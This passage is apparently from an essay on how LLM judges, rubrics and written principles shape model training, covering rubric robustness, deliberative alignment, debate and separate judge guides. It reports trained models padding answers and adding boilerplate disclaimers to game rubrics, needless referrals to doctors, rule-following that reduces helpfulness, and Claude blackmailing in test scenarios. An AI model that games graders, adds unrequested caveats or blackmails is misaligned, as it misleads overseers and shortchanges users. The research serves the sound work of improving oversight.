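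Mahmoud and colleagues looked for subtler faults in ordinary rubrics. They compared the medical model trained with their strong judge to the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it judged without them. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

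Criteria that ask for some content or feature to be present had 90.2 percent of the reward weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content had 8.6 percent. During training, the share of criteria the model satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for the second. Mahmoud and colleagues think the imbalance encourages long answers, with boilerplate disclaimers as one easy way to score, but they call this evidence correlational.

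The panel's preference for the untrained model may be exaggerated. When judging without rubrics, the panel had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable, but it penalizes the kind of answer the trained model had learned to write. It does not easily explain the drop in factual correctness, however.

Developers who revise a principle after a bad verdict will often add to this imbalance, because it is easier to write down something an answer should include, such as advice to see a doctor, than to list all the ways an answer can go wrong.

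Training also does little to discourage padding if the grader doesn't mark it down. In *RubricRobustness*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu took answers that graders had already scored and damaged them by reversing the meaning of statements, deleting parts of the answer or adding irrelevant text. They used two popular benchmarks, HealthBench and WildBench, which covers general questions.

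Scores fell sharply as more statements were reversed, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and the researchers often had to alter more than 35 percent of the sentences before the score dropped by even 25 percent. This may be due to the rubrics rather than the graders. If a rubric only lists what a good answer contains, even a competent reader who applies it will pass an answer that contains all of it along with several irrelevant paragraphs.

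Developers also cannot count on graders to catch every false statement. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports an experiment in which DeepSeek-V3.2 inserted errors into o3's answers to HealthBench questions. Three strong graders then scored the answers with and without the errors, and each grader most often gave both versions the same score. Sharma and colleagues' reversals could cover a large part of an answer, but a rubric may have no criterion that covers a single wrong figure.

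Rewriting can repair such gaps. In *RubricArmor*, one model tries to write a seriously flawed answer that passes the whole rubric. For example, a rubric about the capital of France checked only for "Paris", so it passed an answer that put Paris in Asia. Another model then revises the rubric until the bad answer fails, and a third checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics written in a single pass. Models trained with the revised rubrics did better than those trained with competing rubrics in 13 of 15 comparisons.

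This is good evidence that better text can produce better models. However, the procedure doesn't check why a bad answer passed. If the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, misapplied a sound criterion, the procedure still revises the rubric, and the revision is a patch for the judge's error. The improvement may come from fixing flawed criteria, from patches that suit GPT-4.1-mini, or from both.

### When the model reads the text

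OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 for its o-series models, which reason before they answer. A capable model can follow a safety policy in its prompt. But as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains, including every policy makes the prompt long and slow to process, and the model may still miss the instruction it needs. OpenAI therefore trained its models to remember the policies.

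Each training request belongs to a safety category, and each category has a written policy. A model with the policy in its prompt reasons about how the policy applies and answers the request. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains a model on the reasoning and the answer, so the trained model has to recall the relevant rules. Later, during reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy grades the answers.

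With this method, a sentence that developers wrote to steer a weak grader becomes an instruction to a stronger model. The trained model may know the safe dose, but it has also learned the line about doctors, and careful reasoning could lead it to apply that line to a nurse on a ward. This is an inference from how the method works, since the experiments on deliberative alignment described here don't use patched policies.

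Rule-like text may make models less useful. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that when models referred to codes of safety rules while answering, they consistently became less helpful but only sometimes became less harmful. Training models to reason with example cases made them less harmful and less likely to refuse innocent requests. A patch usually begins with a case, and that case may be more useful to keep than the rule.

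Anthropic also uses its constitution as training text, and it has moved away from bare rules. In January 2026 it wrote that explaining its intentions and reasons thoroughly makes the document more likely to cultivate good values. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models should "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". The constitution has an example similar to the line about doctors. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person, Anthropic fears that Claude might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping.

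Anthropic's experiments test only part of that prediction about how a narrow rule generalizes. *Teaching Claude why*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, describes training meant to stop Claude from using blackmail in invented scenarios. Training on examples very similar to the test reduced blackmail there but didn't improve results on a separate assessment of Claude's behaviour. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent, and training on the same responses with ethical reasoning included cut it to 3 percent.

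Training on text about the constitution also changed behaviour. Anthropic describes first training a model on documents, such as discussions of who Claude is and fictional stories, and then on a small set of chats that get it used to conversation. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although this material was very different from the test. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*, a separate study from the Anthropic Fellows Program found that models kept to their intended values better in unfamiliar situations if they trained on texts explaining those values before examples of behaviour.

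These experiments are fairly strong evidence that a model can learn from what a specification says about its values, and that reasons help. But they don't compare a clean constitution with a patched one. Blackmail is also an easy case in one respect, because there are good reasons against it that a model can apply elsewhere. Developers would struggle to explain the line about doctors in the same way. Their real reason is that the judge can't recognise a safe dose, which gives the trained model no reason to send anyone to a doctor.

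## What can be changed instead of the principles?

If a judge can't recognise a safe dose, its developers can keep the principle "prefer the answer that is accurate about medical risk" and instead change what the judge sees, how they question it, which model does the judging, or who checks the verdicts. Which change helps depends on why the judge fails.

### Supplying facts and checks

If the judge lacks a fact, developers can add it to the case instead of to the principle. The fact can come from a reference answer, a search or an expert's note. For a question about methotrexate, a search can give the judge the facts about the drug, so the specification needn't name any drug. Feng and colleagues built a grader that searches Wikipedia. It marked correct answers down about half as much as judges given only the reference answers, but it needed searches and an extra model call for every question.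 Experts' notes cost more, though one note can serve many similar questions.

A search can also return the wrong page, and even a good judge may not catch the error. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5 false answer keys, it followed them almost every time, as the task required. But a judge that defers so readily might also accept a wrong dose from a retrieved note.

If a judge can't follow a calculation or an argument even when it has the facts, developers can replace it with a stronger model or one trained to reason. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, thinking before the verdict raised small judges' accuracy on reasoning tasks by about 20 points.

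A model's general reputation poorly predicts how well it judges. When judges in *Time to REFLECT* read an agent's whole reasoning record at once, GPT-OSS-120B detected the planted fault in 45.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 37.1 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 19.3 percent, though ties may explain part of the difference.

Better judges can be expensive. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, switching from a company's cheaper model to its higher-priced one multiplied the cost by about eight for OpenAI and three for Google, but hardly changed it for DeepSeek.

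A program can do some of the judge's reasoning, such as counting words, multiplying doses or running code, with almost no compute per answer. But it can check only what somebody has stated exactly, and the check may be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that some tests in BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, didn't match the tasks' written descriptions. A program that adds up doses also has to find them in the answer, and it might miss "two tablets every four hours".

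### Training the judge to follow the text

If a judge has the right fact but overrides it, training would probably help more than another reminder. Developers could collect cases in which the text contradicts the judge's beliefs, and train the judge to give the verdict that the text requires. Lee and colleagues consider this promising but didn't test it.

OpenAI has done something similar with gpt-oss-safeguard, which it made by fine-tuning its open gpt-oss models. As OpenAI explained in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the approach comes from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched human experts' judgments under a written policy. In an internal test, models classified each text under several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if every label was right. OpenAI reports these results:

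| Size | gpt-oss | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 32.1% | 43.6% |
| 120 billion parameters | 32.5% | 46.3% |

The much more general gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2 percent. The figures are low partly because small error rates on each policy add up, as they do with long lists of criteria. The extra training helped, but the test doesn't isolate cases where a policy contradicts the model's beliefs, so it can't show whether such training stops a judge from overriding the policy's text.

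Developers can instead train the judge on expert labels, but they have to collect the labels and repeat the training when they adopt a new base model. The judge may also learn habits that the experts never wrote down. It would then reach the intended verdicts even if the wording of the principles misleads everyone else, and the developers would be less likely to notice the error in the wording.

OpenAI concedes that traditional classifiers can do better than a judge that reads the policy. These classifiers don't take the policy as input, so there is no reason to reword it for them. But developers have to retrain them when the policy changes.

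### Dividing up the work

If a judge can handle single criteria but not long lists, developers can put each criterion in a separate call. This made GPT-4.1 about 12 points more accurate in the tests by Pan and colleagues. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the three cheaper language models cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much when they graded criteria one at a time, even though the number of requests grew with the number of criteria. Training can also reduce the interference between criteria.

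Developers can also divide the answer instead of the criteria. In *Time to REFLECT*, judges with a rubric found many more of the planted faults when they worked through the material piece by piece:

| Judge | Reports: whole | Reports: in pieces | Reasoning: whole | Reasoning: in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 55.3% | 37.1% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 56.9% | 24.1% | 55.4% |

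Some of this gain may again come from fewer ties. Judging in pieces also has a weakness, because judges were better at noticing shallow reflection or drift from the topic when they read the whole text. Every paragraph of an answer can be sound while the answer as a whole misses the question. Judging criteria separately could cause a similar problem if one criterion makes sense only in light of another.

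### Sending doubtful cases to people

Developers can have people review the verdicts that the judge is unsure about, as OpenAI recommends. But a judge's confidence may be a poor guide to its errors. In six of the seven collections with rating scales, a randomly chosen correct verdict from Jev had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 57 to 70 percent of the time, according to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. With the learner essays, the figure was 49 percent, no better than chance.

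That study sent Jev's doubtful verdicts to other AI judges, not to people. With the cheaper language models as reviewers, this never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with a confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, because the judges shared too many errors. Informed people should help more because they are less likely to make the same mistakes, but they can correct only the verdicts sent to them.

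Unstable verdicts may be a better warning of error than low confidence. Ba and colleagues tested a risk score based partly on whether verdicts change. Their results imply that about 50 percent of the verdicts are wrong in the riskier half of the cases, and nearly a quarter in the other half. Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of the apparently safe verdicts as well as the riskier half.

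Human review is slow. If a training run needs 50,000 comparisons and people spend two minutes on each of a tenth of them, the review takes about 167 hours. People also need good instructions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who ranked answers to users at risk of self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped users in other regions.

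### Can another model help a weak judge?

When the judge is weaker than the model it grades and developers have no stronger judge to use, one proposed solution is debate. One model argues for an answer, another can argue against it, and the judge decides after reading both. Checking a specific objection may be easier for the judge than finding the fault without help.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether hearing from a critic helps a weaker judge assess answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and both argued their positions for two rounds. The judge then labelled the answer correct or incorrect. The same judge also labelled answers after hearing only the proposer. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and how well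 it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

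The three large gains are statistically significant, unlike the two small differences. A simpler prompt reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points, so part of that gain depended on the prompt's wording.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held for gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen pair. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said, so the figure fell to between 16 and 31 percent. The judges that gained nothing were also the two weakest on the programming problems, so debate didn't help where help seemed most needed. But with only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of these two conditions from that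 of general ability.

Where debate did help, it made the judge less likely to approve wrong answers, the error most likely to teach a trained model bad habits. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time whether or not they saw the later rebuttals, so developers can save money by asking for only one critique.

Weak judges may do better if the advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step and gave the judge the result. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3 percent better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. This comparison used only one pair of advisers. Advisers who share a false belief would also have no disagreement to resolve.

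In the tenfold dose example, a critic that knows the medicine could tell the judge that 40 grams is ten times the daily limit. The judge can check the multiplication, but it has to trust the critic about the limit. Elasky and colleagues used tasks with answers that a program could verify, and they hypothesize that the benefit extends to less clear-cut tasks. They also measured only the labels and didn't train a model on them.

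### A separate guide for the judge

Many of these remedies still need some text, such as facts, worked examples or a required output format. Developers can put this text in a judge guide, a document written for one judge and kept separate from the specification. The judge reads both documents, while the public and any model trained on the principles take only the specification as the statement of what the developers want.

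OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, already had this division. Mu and colleagues started from two agreed policies, one classifying unsafe requests and the other stating how the assistant should respond to each kind. They then broke the policies into yes-or-no propositions about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology or judgmental language. A grader model received a prompt with examples for each proposition and estimated the probability that it was true. The total reward was

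R = H + w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ

where H is a preference model's score for helpfulness, each p is a probability from the grader or a combination of several, and each w is a weight fitted so that better answers rank higher. When the grader made mistakes, the researchers tuned its prompts by hand against 518 answers they had labelled themselves. The policies could stay the same.

On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the resulting model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. The method's advantage over doing no safety training was small on this measure. The method also still needed a capable grader. The smallest grader averaged 43.8 percent accuracy on the propositions, and the largest averaged 93.6 percent. The largest grader's figure may be slightly too high, since it comes from the same answers that the researchers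 used for tuning.

A separate guide can also be much shorter than a specification. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard lacks detail if its policy is too short and may get confused if it is too long. It advises developers with several categories of policy to compress each to between 300 and 600 tokens, including definitions and one or two examples of each kind. Putting more policies in one prompt caused "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". Claude's constitution is far longer than 600 tokens, so a developer who wanted both a full statement of values and gpt-oss-safeguard as the judge would need two texts anyway.

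OpenAI has also published teen-safety policies as prompts that developers can give to gpt-oss-safeguard. The policy on dangerous activities mentions the "Benadryl Challenge" and the "blackout challenge", two dares from social media. Naming the dares helps a judge that might not otherwise recognise them, but the names soon go out of date, so they belong in a text that developers can replace without seeming to change their values.

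An entry in a judge guide for the paracetamol cases might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principle it serves | "Prefer the answer that is accurate about medical risk" |
| Text for the judge | "Paracetamol: at most 4 grams in 24 hours for healthy adults, less with liver disease. Add up the day's doses before comparing them with the limit." |
| Reason | The judge passed 40 grams a day, and 1 gram every three hours |
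| Judge and date | The model, its version and the day the entry was added |
| Next check | When the judge or its settings change |

This entry contains a fact and a procedure that informed readers already use. But if the developers want answers to give a suicide-hotline number that works where the user lives, that requirement is part of their intention and belongs in the specification.

A guide doesn't protect the trained model from bad rewards. If developers move the line about doctors into the guide, readers will no longer mistake it for one of the developers' values, but the trained model will still learn to add referrals.

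The main objection to keeping two documents is that they can stop matching. Developers may revise a principle and forget to update the guide, so the judge keeps enforcing the old version. Or the guide may accumulate unpublished decisions until it becomes the real policy and the specification is only public relations. The grader prompts used by Mu and colleagues contained descriptions of the policies, and such copies can easily become outdated.

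The objection is sound, but a single document can also drift from the developers' intention, as it did with the nurse exception, and readers can't tell which words caused the drift. With two documents, developers can measure the gap by giving informed people only the specification, giving the judge both texts, and comparing their verdicts on the same cases. Because each entry in the guide names the principle it serves, developers also know which entries to recheck when a principle changes. Publishing the guide would also let outsiders look for hidden policies. All this takes regular work, and developers who won't do it may be better off with one short document.

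### When is a patch defensible?

Sometimes a patch is the best option. For example, a hospital may have to run its judge on its own computers, which can only run a small model, while its assistant is already answering patients. If the line about doctors makes that judge more accurate, as in the earlier invented example, and the hospital can't add the relevant facts in time, it has good reason to use the line.

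A patch to compensate for an incapable judge is defensible when no better judge is available, wrong verdicts would do harm soon, and the developers label and date the patch and test whether it can be removed each time the judge changes. The patch should go in the judge guide if there is one. If the judge can read only the specification, the patch and its label should both go there, so that nobody mistakes it for a permanent value.

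OpenAI already recommends experimenting with adding and removing policies when gpt-oss-safeguard has to apply several. A removal test applies the same idea to a single patch:

1. When adding the patch, save the case that prompted it. Collect other cases that it should help, cases that it might spoil, and ordinary ones. For the line about doctors, include a wrong dose with a referral and a right dose without one. Have informed people record the intended verdict for each.
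2. When the judge changes, run the new judge on every case with the patch and without it. Keep everything else the same, including the order of the answers. Repeat some runs to see how often verdicts change by chance. A new version, prompt format or reasoning setting counts as a change of judge.
3. Count the cases that the judge gets right only with the patch, and those that it gets right only without it. The remaining cases don't help to decide between the two texts.
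4. Remove the patch unless it clearly helps. Suppose that out of 200 cases, the new judge is right on 4 only with the patch and on 7 only without it. The difference could easily be luck, but a patch that distorts the text should have to earn its place. If one of the 4 involves a lethal dose, add the missing fact to the guide before deleting the line.
5. Test the patches together as well as singly. If two of them do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both brings the old error back.
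6. After the next round of training, repeat the comparison on answers from the newly trained model, which may contain faults that the saved cases lack. Keep the old cases for the next judge, even if the patch is gone.
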